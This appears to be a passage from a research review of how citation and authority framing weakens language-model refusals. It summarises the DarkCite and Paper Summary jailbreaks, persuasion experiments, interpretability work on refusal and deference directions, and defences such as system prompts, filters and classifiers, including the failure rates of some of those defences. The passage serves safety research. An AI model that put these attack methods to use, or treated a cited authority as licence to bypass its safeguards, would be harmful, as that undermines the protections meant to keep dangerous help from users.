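The increase may not reflect deference. The scene cast the model as a chemistry student, and a famous chemist who questions a student about a synthesis could be teaching, while a stranger who asks the same thing is more suspicious. The model may have complied because the scene seemed more innocent, not because the person was famous. Comparing a famous footballer with an unknown chemistry lecturer would help separate the two explanations.

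### Whether newer models resist persuasion better

The average effect of persuasion fell from about 39 points in the 2025 study to 16 in the 2026 study. The effect of authority fell from about 65 points to 10.

Meincke and colleagues attribute the overall decline partly to the earlier study's smaller model, which did not reason before answering, and partly to its easier request, which was for an insult. The easier request can't explain much, since persuasion raised compliance by 39 points for insults and by 38 for lidocaine. But a request about lidocaine is milder than one about an opioid, so the harder requests in 2026 may still account for some of the decline.

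The newer models also sometimes recognised the tactics. One reasoning trace included a remark that the user was trying to flatter the model. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make their prompts subtler, for example by hiding the time pressure in a long list of dull technical details. The blunter prompts from 2025 would probably have done worse on these models, in which case the fall from 39 points to 16 understates how much resistance has improved. Attackers can also write subtler prompts, though.

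A model's age doesn't fully determine its resistance. In 2025, the same researchers repeated their experiment on GPT-4o, a larger model from the same generation as GPT-4o mini. They tested 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12, GPT-4o always complied with the control prompt, and in 10 it never complied with either prompt. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. The average increase across all 49 was at most about six points, because persuasion did not raise compliance in the other 22.

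This runs against an earlier finding by Zeng and colleagues that GPT-4 was easier to persuade than GPT-3.5 in the first few rounds of attack. They suggested that more capable models might understand persuasion better and so be more vulnerable to it. Their prompts never worked on Claude 1 or Claude 2 in three rounds. Differences in safety training may matter more than a model's size or age.

The ten combinations in which GPT-4o never complied are the most relevant to jailbreaks, which usually target requests that a model almost always refuses. The same increase in odds that raised compliance from 25% to 35% would raise it from 1% to only 1.6%. An appeal to authority with an effect this small could not take a model from 0% to 66%, the average that DarkCite reached. But DarkCite was tested on older models, and the famous developer had a far larger effect on GPT-4o mini, so authority could still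 explain much of DarkCite's success.

### Endorsements from students to physicians

The Wharton experiments compared two people at a time. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested four levels of expertise each in algebra, law and medicine. They added a line to each multiple-choice question saying that a person of a given rank thought a certain answer was correct. In medicine, the ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. The line gave no reasons, so only the person's title changed.

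The tests covered 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how an endorsement of a wrong answer changed three models' accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Model | Accuracy with no endorsement | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 54.3% | −1.9 points | −3.3 | −9.3 | −35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.3% | +2.4 points | −0.6 | −3.8 | −22.5 |
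| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52.3% | +18.1 points | +15.2 | +9.4 | −6.3 |

A wrong answer from a student made Qwen more accurate, perhaps because the extra line helped it respond in the right format. Comparing the ranks avoids this problem, since every endorsed prompt had the extra line. Accuracy was lower after a physician's wrong answer than after a first-year student's, by about 34 points for DeepSeek, 25 for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

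For DeepSeek and Gemma, most of the fall came between the chief resident and the physician, so the pattern is closer to a threshold than to a gradual decline.

The pattern had exceptions in other fields. In algebra, DeepSeek's accuracy fell 20.9 points after a high-school student's wrong answer and 22.8 after a professor's. It answered only 27.6% of those questions correctly on its own, so it may have accepted almost anyone's answer. In law, Gemma 3 12B lost more accuracy after a wrong answer from a third-year law student than after one from a law clerk.

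Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. But they read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering. The 2026 Wharton study is better evidence because its models could reason first.

Deferring to a physician can be right. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 38 points when the physician endorsed the correct answer, and it is reasonable for a model that is right about half the time to defer to a qualified doctor. A famous person's promise that a chatbot will help with a request is much weaker evidence that the chatbot should help.

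Status matters as well as expertise. In *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Burton (2026) reports that lower-status agents in simulated conversations between AI agents were more likely to follow harmful requests. Most models that Schuster and colleagues tested trusted named individuals less than newspapers or governments. Most models that Kumar and Chopra tested followed a wrong answer more readily when a source endorsed it than when the user did.

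An expert's title and writing style may affect models in a similar way. Mammen and colleagues recorded models' internal values while the models read correct answers in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, with no titles attached. They then subtracted the average difference between the two sets of values while the models answered new questions, which made the models more accurate when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. If style and title share a representation, a document written like a research paper could carry some of a named expert's authority.

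### Approving a request and supplying its content

The studies use the word "endorsement" for different things. Suppose a model had been trained to refuse questions about boiling eggs. A user could bring in a famous chef in three ways:

- the chef says that the model will answer the question;
- the chef says that eggs take eight minutes;
- the chef wrote an article about boiling eggs, and the user wants a summary.

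The chef's promise resembles the 2025 Wharton prompt because it concerns whether the model should answer, not eggs. Under rules like OpenAI's, it should have no effect, because the chef is not in the chain of command. The claim about eight minutes resembles the medical endorsements because it is evidence about the answer, but it is of little use to an attacker, who would already have the information.

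In the authority-citation jailbreak, the article implies that the information is already published and gives the model an ordinary task. It doesn't give permission or supply the answer. A model could comply regardless of who wrote the article.

If citations weaken refusals mainly through authority, a famous author should weaken them more than an unknown one. If the document itself matters more, its subject and type should have a greater effect than its author. In the citation attacks, citing GitHub worked better than citing research papers for malware requests, which favours the document explanation. However, official-looking pages were less successful without their logos, which suggests that authority plays some part.

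The Wharton controls suggest a way to measure both effects. Researchers could attribute the same egg-boiling method to a famous chef or an unknown neighbour, and present it as an article or a remark in conversation. All four prompts would ask for a summary and use the same words for the subject. Comparing the chef with the neighbour would measure the effect of authority, and comparing the article with the remark would measure the effect of the document. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with requests that models normally refuse.

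The answer would also help predict how well newer models resist citations. Their resistance to persuasion seems to depend partly on detecting the tactic. Flattery and artificial deadlines are fairly easy to detect, but a request to summarise an article looks like ordinary work, so a model that resists the Wharton prompts could still be vulnerable to a citation.

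## What happens inside the model

Researchers have offered two explanations for why citations weaken refusals. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model answers as though the prompt included the cited source's text. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model classifies the request as harmless. Kumar and Chopra did not study refusals, but their experiments suggest that models may learn to defer to sources over other signals, which could also weaken refusals.

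All three explanations could be partly right. The evidence for retrieval and classification comes from actual jailbreaks but relies on rough measurements. The evidence for deference comes from better-controlled experiments, but they used trivia questions, which models have no reason to refuse.

### Recalling a document that may not exist

During pre-training, models learn to connect some references with the contents of the works they name. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most language models. A model given only that reference could describe the paper's main idea. The researchers propose that DarkCite exploits this ability by using a citation to lead the model to recall a hidden document, which then guides its answer. They call this implicit retrieval-augmented generation because the document would come from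 the model's training instead of an outside source.

To test the idea, Yang and colleagues generated citations to research papers on a dangerous subject and had the target model expand each citation into a document. They then compared the model's responses to prompts with no citation, with a citation, and with the document. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Yang and colleagues measured the difference between two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

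D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible token x. The result is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a model usually refuses questions about boiling eggs, and its response can only begin with "Sorry" or "The".

| Prompt | "Sorry" | "The" | Divergence of the document prompt from this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a document | 10% | 90% | 0 |
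| With a citation | 20% | 80% | 0.04 |
| With neither | 90% | 10% | 1.76 |

The middle figure is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.04. By this measure, the citation prompt is very close to the document prompt, and the plain question is far from both.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern. The probabilities with a citation closely matched those with a document. On a map made with t-SNE, which places similar items close together, responses to prompts with a citation or a document formed one group, separate from responses to prompts with neither. Yang and colleagues conclude that a citation works much like a retrieved document.

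But the egg example produces this pattern without any recall. The citation and document prompts are similar only because both usually get an answer, while the plain question usually gets a refusal. If the model mostly refused the uncited prompts in Yang and colleagues' test, their comparison may have mostly measured the difference between answering and refusing.

A bigger problem is that the target model wrote the documents from the citations, so each document contained roughly what that model would say when given the citation. Putting this text back into the prompt would probably produce similar output, whether or not the model had ever read a real paper on the subject.

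The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why DarkCite's invented references work, because a model can't recall a document that never existed. It can still infer the subject from the title and draw on what it learned about that subject. This weaker version of the hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the citation matters, because a heading with no author or journal could have the same effect.

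A better test would use real papers with unusual but harmless findings. Suppose a published article recommends boiling eggs for 11 minutes at a reduced temperature. If a model recalls the article, its answers should include those details more often when the prompt cites that article than when the prompt cites an invented one with a similar title. Researchers should compare the answers with the published text, not with a document the model wrote.

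### Reading the middle layers as words

Lin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's intermediate calculations. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Dozens of layers update these numbers in turn, and a final step converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

A technique called the logit lens applies this final step to the numbers from an earlier layer. This ranks words by how likely the model would be to output them if its calculations stopped there. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" might top the ranking well before the last layer.

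Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers on activations from different layers and found that activations already differed between malicious and ordinary requests in the early layers. In their account, the middle layers then associate a request with positive words such as "Sure" or negative words such as "Sorry", and the later layers turn these into an answer or a refusal. A jailbreak disrupts the link between the early detection of harm and the negative words.

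Lin and colleagues applied the logit lens to the Paper Summary Attack. The highest-ranked emotional words in the middle layers were all positive or neutral, much as for harmless questions. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the model had classed the request as harmless. Four other jailbreaks produced a more confused mixture of emotional words.

In Zhou and colleagues' account, the early layers can detect a malicious request even when the jailbreak works. Positive words in the middle layers suggest that the model is on course to comply, but they don't show that it failed to detect the harm.

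For the four other jailbreaks, Lin and colleagues analysed only prompts that had succeeded, 100 for each attack. If they chose the Paper Summary Attack prompts in the same way, signs of compliance are hardly surprising. They would also need to examine prompts that used the same attack but failed. Another useful control would keep the paper summary but replace the harmful question with a harmless one about eggs. If the middle layers looked the same, the words might reflect the long academic text rather than how the model classed the question.

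### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Later work offers a more direct way to separate the detection of harm from the decision to refuse. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some properties of a prompt correspond to a direction in that space. To find a refusal direction, researchers average a model's activations over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over many harmless ones:

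r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the model's activations controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Newer work cited by Kumar and Chopra finds that refusal involves more than one direction, although steering along the different directions has similar effects.

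*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a separate refusal direction just after it, where the model is about to answer. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so a prompt could activate one without the other.

The researchers then examined successful prompts from three jailbreaks. DAN gives the model a character to play, PAIR rewords the request, and CodeAttack disguises it as a programming task.

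| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active | Both strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |

The DAN result shows that a model can comply with a request without classing it as harmless. The PAIR result is hard to explain with simple accounts of refusal, because the model answered while its refusal signal was active. Chua and colleagues also found that signs of harmfulness returned while the model was writing its answer, apparently too late to stop it.

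None of these jailbreaks cites a source. PAIR is probably the closest to DarkCite because both reword the request in milder terms. DarkCite may therefore also suppress the harmfulness signal, which would support the classification explanation. The Paper Summary Attack is less similar because it leaves the harmful question in plain words and surrounds it with other text.

The separation of harmfulness and refusal also fits Meguimtsop and Acuna's finding that models often help with requests they would call misconduct if asked.

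A model could also register the harm but give it less weight. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) formalises this idea by dividing a prompt into a goal, such as learning how to boil an egg, and a framing, such as a request to summarise an article. In this description, the model weights each payoff of complying according to the framing, adds up the results, and complies if the total exceeds a threshold.

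Suppose an answer has a usefulness of +3 and a risk of −5, and the model complies only if their weighted total is above zero. With equal weights, the total is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1, so the model refuses. If citing an article shifts the weights to 0.7 for usefulness and 0.3 for risk, the total becomes 0.6 and the model complies, although neither the usefulness nor the risk has changed. This is a way to describe the behaviour, and models may not calculate anything like it.

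A citation could also change what a request implies about the user. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a small test with 24 requests that could have good or bad purposes, such as how to get into a locked phone. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 33% of them when the context was innocent, 62% without context, and 71% when the context was harmful. An internal direction for the user's apparent intent distinguished innocent from harmful contexts moderately well. When there was no context, the requests the model refused also tended to fall on the harmful side of this direction.

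A request to summarise a journal article might similarly suggest that the user is a student or researcher. If so, the model would be misjudging the user's purpose, even if it recognised the subject as dangerous. But the contexts in this test were users' statements about themselves, so the result concerns agreement with users more than deference to sources, and 24 requests to one small model are too few for a firm conclusion.

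### A note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra tested source deference with trivia questions. Each prompt listed a correct and an incorrect answer, and the model replied in a short sentence. One version of the prompt had no note, another had a note attributing the correct answer to a verified source, and the third had a note attributing the wrong answer to a verified source. The model flipped if it answered correctly without a note but gave the wrong answer when the note attributed that answer to the source.

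For example, Qwen3.5 27B said that Ophelia was a moon of Uranus when there was no note, but that it was a moon of Saturn when the note said so. The note flipped between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models:

| Model | Correct answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.9% |
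| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% |

Kumar and Chopra also had a user claim to be an expert and endorse the wrong answer. This raised Grok 4.20's rate of wrong answers by 0.8 points, compared with 79.6 for the verified source. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 20.8 and 79.3. The difference was smaller for Qwen3.5, where the user had 85% as much effect as the source.

Some of the gap may come from wording, because the source's answer was "verified" while the user was only "pretty sure". The word "verified" can change a model's answer. Qwen3.5 was asked in which century Louis IV and Louis V were kings of France. It correctly said the 10th when a note said that one source suggested the 11th, and also when a note said that the 11th was strongly suggested. It switched to the 11th only when the note attributed that answer to a verified source.

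This note is also quite different from a bibliographic reference, because it has no author or title and includes both the answer and a statement that someone has checked it.

### Removing the source direction

Kumar and Chopra tested whether deference to sources and agreement with users depend on the same internal signal by calculating a direction for each. For the source direction, they averaged the activations for prompts in which a source endorsed a wrong answer, then subtracted the average for prompts with no note. They calculated the user direction in the same way.

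They then removed each direction from the activations with a method called projection removal:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v,

where h is the original activation, v is the direction, scaled to have a length of 1, and α sets how much of it to remove. The dot product h · v measures how far h extends along v. With α = 1, the new activation h′ has no component along v.

The calculation is easy to follow in two dimensions. If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then

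- h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2
- h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new point has no component along v, because 0.8 × 0.6 + (−0.6) × 0.8 = 0. The part of h perpendicular to v is unchanged. In a model, the same calculation can remove the signal associated with a source without changing the perpendicular components.

The table shows how removing each direction changed the share of wrong answers the models accepted from a source and from a user.

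| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answers endorsed by a source | Wrong answers endorsed by a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Kumar and Chopra found that removing the source direction cut deference to sources by 64 to 78 points. It had much less effect on agreement with users in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, but in OLMo-3.1 it reduced that agreement by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. The two directions are therefore clearly separate in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, but only partly separate in OLMo-3.1.

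Agreement with users also started lower, so it had less room to fall. Judging from Kumar and Chopra's figures, GPT-OSS accepted about 96% of wrong answers from sources and 34% of those from users before they removed anything. But the lower starting rate can't fully explain the result for GPT-OSS, because removing the source direction made the model agree with users more often.

### Two directions that almost coincide

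The source and user directions were nearly parallel, which makes their different effects surprising. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.90 to 0.995 in the layers Kumar and Chopra tested, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

In GPT-OSS, the cosine similarity between the source and user directions was 0.995. Subtracting the part of the source direction that lies along the user direction would leave about 10% of its length (√(1 − 0.995²)). Yet removing the user direction from the model reduced deference to sources by only 9.4 points, while removing the source direction reduced it by 77.5. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents the presence of an endorsement, and that the small difference between the directions determines whether the model treats the endorsement as coming from a source or a user. They haven't isolated that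 difference, so this explanation is still a guess.

A second experiment better supports the distinction. Each prompt identified the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same claim. Kumar and Chopra calculated the difference between the activations for the two kinds of speaker, removed the part common to both, and used the remainder to shift the model's activations without changing the prompt's text.

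Shifting the models' activations from source towards user closed 55% to 61% of the gap between their deference to the source and their deference to the user. Shifting the activations the other way made the models defer more to the user. Both effects appeared in all three models, at five neighbouring layers and with three wordings. In Qwen3.5, shifts at random tokens had almost no effect.

Kumar and Chopra also calculated a broader authority direction by averaging the effects of correct and incorrect endorsements. Adding it to prompts with no source flipped 16% to 59% of correct answers in four open models. Removing it from prompts with a wrong source cut wrong answers from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5, but only from 59.9% to 44.0% in GPT-OSS. They chose the layer and strength that worked best in each test, so these effects are probably somewhat larger than settings chosen in advance would produce.

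Some answers counted as recoveries were also less clear than the percentages suggest. In one, OLMo-3.1 still gave Barack Obama's birth year as 1959 before giving the correct year, 1961, at the end.

Adding the authority direction also made GPT-OSS give in more often to users who kept insisting on a false claim, from 39% of test conversations to 91%. Some of that increase may come from damage to the model's output, which becomes repetitive in a published example. Still, the result fits the idea that deferring to sources and agreeing with users rely on many of the same mechanisms.

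### Models that don't fit the pattern

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never followed the wrong source, so capable models don't inevitably defer to a verified source. Kumar and Chopra could score only 77% of its responses, compared with more than 90% for every other model, but that gap seems unlikely to explain such a low flip rate. They couldn't examine its activations because it is a closed model.

OLMo-2 followed sources and users to a similar degree, and its internal results are hard to interpret. Removing the source direction reduced deference to sources by 65.9 points, but removing a direction associated with the model's usual role as an assistant reduced it by 70.1 points. In the other three models, removing the assistant direction had almost no effect. Kumar and Chopra therefore exclude OLMo-2 from their conclusion about separate source and user signals.

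Gemma-4 accepted many wrong answers from sources, but removing the authority direction only cut wrong answers from 58.7% to 55.8%. Adding the direction seemed to flip 10.6% of answers at first, but only 1.7% in a rerun. The direction tracked how strongly the note endorsed an answer, but it doesn't seem to have controlled whether the model followed that endorsement, or at least changing a single direction at one layer wasn't enough to affect this.

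Gemma-4's results are a reason for caution about all the internal evidence. A pattern that changes with the source may not affect the model's behavior, so researchers also have to alter the pattern and see whether the model behaves differently.

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that accept images contain credibility estimates for eight news outlets, and that these estimates affect the models' judgements. The study concerns credibility, so it doesn't show that citing a trusted outlet would weaken a refusal.

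### One direction or a different one for each question

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, reached a different conclusion about averaged directions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice medical questions, with hints attributed to people ranging from a first-year student to a qualified physician. Wrong hints attributed to the physician reduced accuracy the most. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma.

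Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer at which the hinted answer became more likely than the correct one and stayed that way. This was layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 28 in Gemma and layer 29 in Qwen. Llama's switch was therefore close to the middle of the model, although they describe all three layers as late.

Joswin and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the correct answer from the model's activations without a hint. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the classifiers' accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% after the change. Guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time, so the classifiers were mostly picking up the wrong answer. The researchers conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

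"Erases" may be too strong. In one example, Gemma reasoned correctly about a patient's condition, so it still had the medical knowledge needed to answer, but it then chose an option that contradicted its reasoning. The classifiers may have detected a change in the letter the model was about to choose rather than a loss of the knowledge behind it.

Joswin and colleagues then calculated how the physician's hint changed the activations for each question. Adding that change to the activations for the same question without a hint produced the hinted answer 63% to 82% of the time. Adding the average change across all questions did so no more than 7% of the time, which was no better than adding a random direction.

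This seems to contradict Kumar and Chopra, but the averaged test had a disadvantage. The hint endorsed A for some questions and B, C or D for others, so averaging the changes across questions would mostly cancel out the information about the letter, which the change for an individual question would include. With no hint in the prompt, even a real signal to trust the physician would not indicate which answer to choose.

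A second test avoids part of this problem because its prompts did contain an answer to trust. Joswin and colleagues calculated the difference between the physician's hint and the first-year student's, then added it to prompts with hints from less senior people. Adding each question's own difference reduced accuracy towards the level seen with the physician. Adding the average difference had almost no effect, which is harder to reconcile with a general signal for authority.

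The methods still use different tokens and layers, which could matter. Joswin and colleagues changed the last token of the prompt just before the model chose a letter, often in the later layers. Kumar and Chopra took most of their directions from the note itself, and in Qwen3.5 from an early layer. A general signal might mark the note as trustworthy early on, then become mixed with the particular answer by the time the model responds. That could explain both results, but nobody seems to have tested it by running both methods on the same models and questions.

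The form of the authority may also matter. Mammen and colleagues improved accuracy in their earlier study by subtracting an average difference between expert and novice writing styles. An averaged direction can therefore have some effect on medical hints, although the one derived from physician and student labels had none.

### From trivia to refusals

These experiments, like other studies of factual claims, measured wrong answers, not refusals. The source direction could strongly affect a trivia answer without affecting whether a model refuses.

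No published study seems to have removed a model's deference to sources and then tested it on harmful requests that include citations. The closest is *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* by Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), which examines whether making a model agree less with users strengthens its refusals. The study used three Qwen3.5 base models, which had not gone through the usual chat training.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They found the feature most associated with flattering or uncritical answers and injected it while training the models on examples of such answers. They intended the injected feature to supply the behaviour during training, so that the models' own weights would learn less of it. They stopped injecting the feature before testing the models.

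In the largest model, sycophancy was 62% lower with this method than with ordinary training on the same examples, but refusals of direct harmful requests were only 2.1% higher. In the smallest model, refusals fell. Injecting random features sometimes improved refusals just as much. Making a model less sycophantic therefore didn't reliably make it better at refusing.

The results were better when the harmful requests came with a line pressing the model to comply. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had made the models much less likely to refuse under this pressure. Some versions trained with the injected feature recovered part of this loss, about 95% of it in the largest model. These were the most successful versions, so the typical benefit was probably smaller.

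If source deference works the same way, reducing it might restore refusals to requests that cite a source but have little effect on requests that don't. However, Wang and colleagues tested pressure from users, and Kumar and Chopra's experiments give some reason to treat user pressure and source deference separately.

A direct test would start with harmful requests that a model normally refuses. Each would appear as a summary task with and without a citation. Researchers would measure the harmfulness, refusal and source signals before the model answered, then alter them one at a time. The three explanations predict different results:

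- **Retrieval:** citations to real papers should make details from those papers more likely to appear, and invented citations should work less well.
- **Classification:** a citation should weaken the harmfulness signal, and restoring that signal should bring back the refusal.
- **Deference:** the harmfulness signal should remain, and removing the source direction should bring back the refusal without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

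The experiment would need several models, because removing the source direction might restore refusals in Qwen3.5 but do nothing in Gemma-4. Kumar and Chopra found no direction in Gemma-4 that controlled deference, even on trivia.

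## Defences and what they cost

A defence against citation attacks can inspect the prompt, the cited source, the model's answer or the model's internal values. In Yang and colleagues' tests on DarkCite, a short instruction to check the source for harm worked better than any filter they tested. Large developers have since built stronger safeguards, but their published results mostly concern jailbreaks in general.

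### Instructions to check the source

Yang and colleagues wrote two system prompts. The first tells the model to verify any reference the user supplies and to tell the user if it can't confirm the reference from its own knowledge. The second tells the model to check the reference material for harmful or misleading content and to decline if it finds any. The table shows each model's defence pass rate on AdvBench, which is the share of attack prompts it handled safely.

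| System prompt | Llama-2 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 0% | 3% | 17% | 11% |
| Verify the source | 64% | 11% | 80% | 53% | 52% |
| Check the source for harm | 86% | 13% | 98% | 99% | 74% |

Checking for harm stopped nearly every attack on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 87% of attacks on Vicuna still succeeded. The 74% average across the four models doesn't describe any of them well, and without Vicuna it would be 94%. Vicuna has weaker safety training than the others, and a system prompt can only make use of what a model has already learned about harm and following instructions.

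Asking a model to verify a source makes little sense if the model can't look anything up. In the example Yang and colleagues print, the model declines because it can't open GitHub, but it couldn't have opened a real repository either. The prompt may therefore work mainly by giving the model a reason to decline. It probably doesn't expose invented citations, since models are bad at recognising them from memory.

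Searching a library catalogue would catch more invented citations, and Yang and colleagues suggest building tools for this, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who cites a real paper. Checking the request for harm avoids this problem because the request is equally dangerous whether or not the cited paper exists. For example, if a model had to refuse questions about boiling eggs, checking that the citation exists would let through a request that cited a real article on cooking eggs, while checking for forbidden content would stop it.

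The experiment does not test a system prompt that warns about harmful requests without mentioning references. Such a prompt might have worked just as well, which would mean the gain came from a general reminder. The harm check also tells the model to decline if it finds anything that *might* be harmful, and that wording would cover much of toxicology.

### Filters and repeated sampling

Yang and colleagues also tried three existing defences. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. OpenAI's moderation service classifies text by type of harm. The third, RA-LLM, makes several copies of the prompt, each with random parts left out, and compares the answers. In this test it used three samples and kept the least harmful answer.

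| Defence | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 45% | 97% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | 76% | 44% | – | – |
| Moderation | 54% | 34% | 71% | 61% |
| RA-LLM | 29% | 7% | 83% | 43% |
| Moderation and RA-LLM | 18% | 5% | 59% | 33% |

These are attack success rates, so lower is better. The perplexity filter made almost no difference. Moderation cut the success rate by about a quarter on every model, and RA-LLM cut it by well over half on the two Llama models but by only a seventh on GPT-3.5.

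Probability may explain part of that pattern. If a prompt gets a harmful answer half the time, three independent answers are all harmful 12.5% of the time. If it gets one 95% of the time, that rises to 86%. Sampling therefore helps least when an attack almost always works, as DarkCite did on GPT-3.5. It also requires generating at least three answers for every one the user sees.

The best combination of filters stopped fewer attacks than the harm-checking prompt on the three models tested with both. On GPT-4, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against moderation and RA-LLM together, compared with 1% against the prompt.

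Lin and colleagues tested three filters on prompts that contained whole summaries of safety papers. Llama Guard was the best of the three when the summaries were of attack papers, but it was nearly useless when they were of defence papers.

| Target model | Attack papers, no filter | Attack papers, Llama Guard | Defence papers, no filter | Defence papers, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 98% | 68% | 78% | 74% |
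| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 7% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 44% | 43% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 76% | 98% | 95% |

OpenAI's moderation service had the opposite bias. It lowered the success rate by no more than 8 points on attack papers but by 2 to 17 points on defence papers, where it beat Llama Guard on every model. The two filters seem to miss different prompts, so running both might catch more than either alone, though Lin and colleagues don't report results for that combination.

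### Rewriting the prompt

A developer can also change the prompt before the model reads it. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) insert punctuation marks at a few points in every prompt, on the theory that small changes disrupt jailbreaks more easily than they disrupt ordinary questions. They found the positions and characters with genetic programming, which starts with many random candidates and repeatedly keeps and recombines the best. They tested the resulting rule on 33 open models and 22 kinds of attack.

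One of the attacks used citations and seems to be based on DarkCite. Its median harmfulness score fell from 9 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, one of the largest drops in the study. This is also one of the few results for a citation attack from a team that did not invent one.

Reš and colleagues compared AlcaTRAz with three other defences and, unusually, also sent each 1,120 harmless questions from Quora. For these questions, a high score means a full and direct answer.

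| Defence | Average harm score under attack | Average score on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 8.62 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 5.70 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 8.28 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 8.35 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 1.10 |

Goal Prioritization, a system prompt that puts safety above helpfulness, made answers to harmless questions much worse and answers to attacks only slightly safer. This weakly suggests that DarkCite's harm check did more than act as a general safety reminder, although the two defences were tested on different models and attacks.

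Llama Guard's score of 1.10 looks like a problem with the set-up. It means hardly any harmless question got a useful answer, yet in tests by Lin and colleagues, Llama Guard let through most of the prompts built on defence papers. Reš and colleagues warn that their settings may have caused the low score and that it may not apply elsewhere.

With AlcaTRAz in place, 26.9% of answers under attack still scored 8 or higher. The judge that scored the results had also guided the search for the rule, so the improvement may be partly specific to that judge. The attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew about the defence could probably do better. The Quora questions were short and general, so they can't show how added punctuation affects a request with a long title and a string of identifiers.

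Adding a defence can also increase harmful output. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that work on the prompt, reports that every defence for single messages increased the success of some attack on some model. The largest effect in the audit was an increase in attack success. In a milder example from the AlcaTRAz data, RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization lowered the average harm score, but the share of answers scoring 8 or higher rose from 49.8% to 52.7% with RA-LLM and to 54.8% with Goal Prioritization.

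### Checking the answer

A citation changes how a request looks without changing whether the answer contains working instructions. This is a good reason to check the answer with a filter that reads only the model's output, which won't include the cited source's name unless the model repeats it.

Llama Guard's results depend heavily on the attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports two sets of tests in which Llama Guard screened models' answers. The filter cut one attack's success rate per try from 83% to 1.5% in the first set and from 93% to 1.4% in the second. Another attack's rate fell only from 52% to 35% and from 86% to 74%, and that attack still worked on 97% of requests when the attacker used every available try. So Llama Guard's uneven record on paper summaries is not unusual for this filter.

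Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the prompt and the answer together as the model writes, because some answers look harmless without the question.

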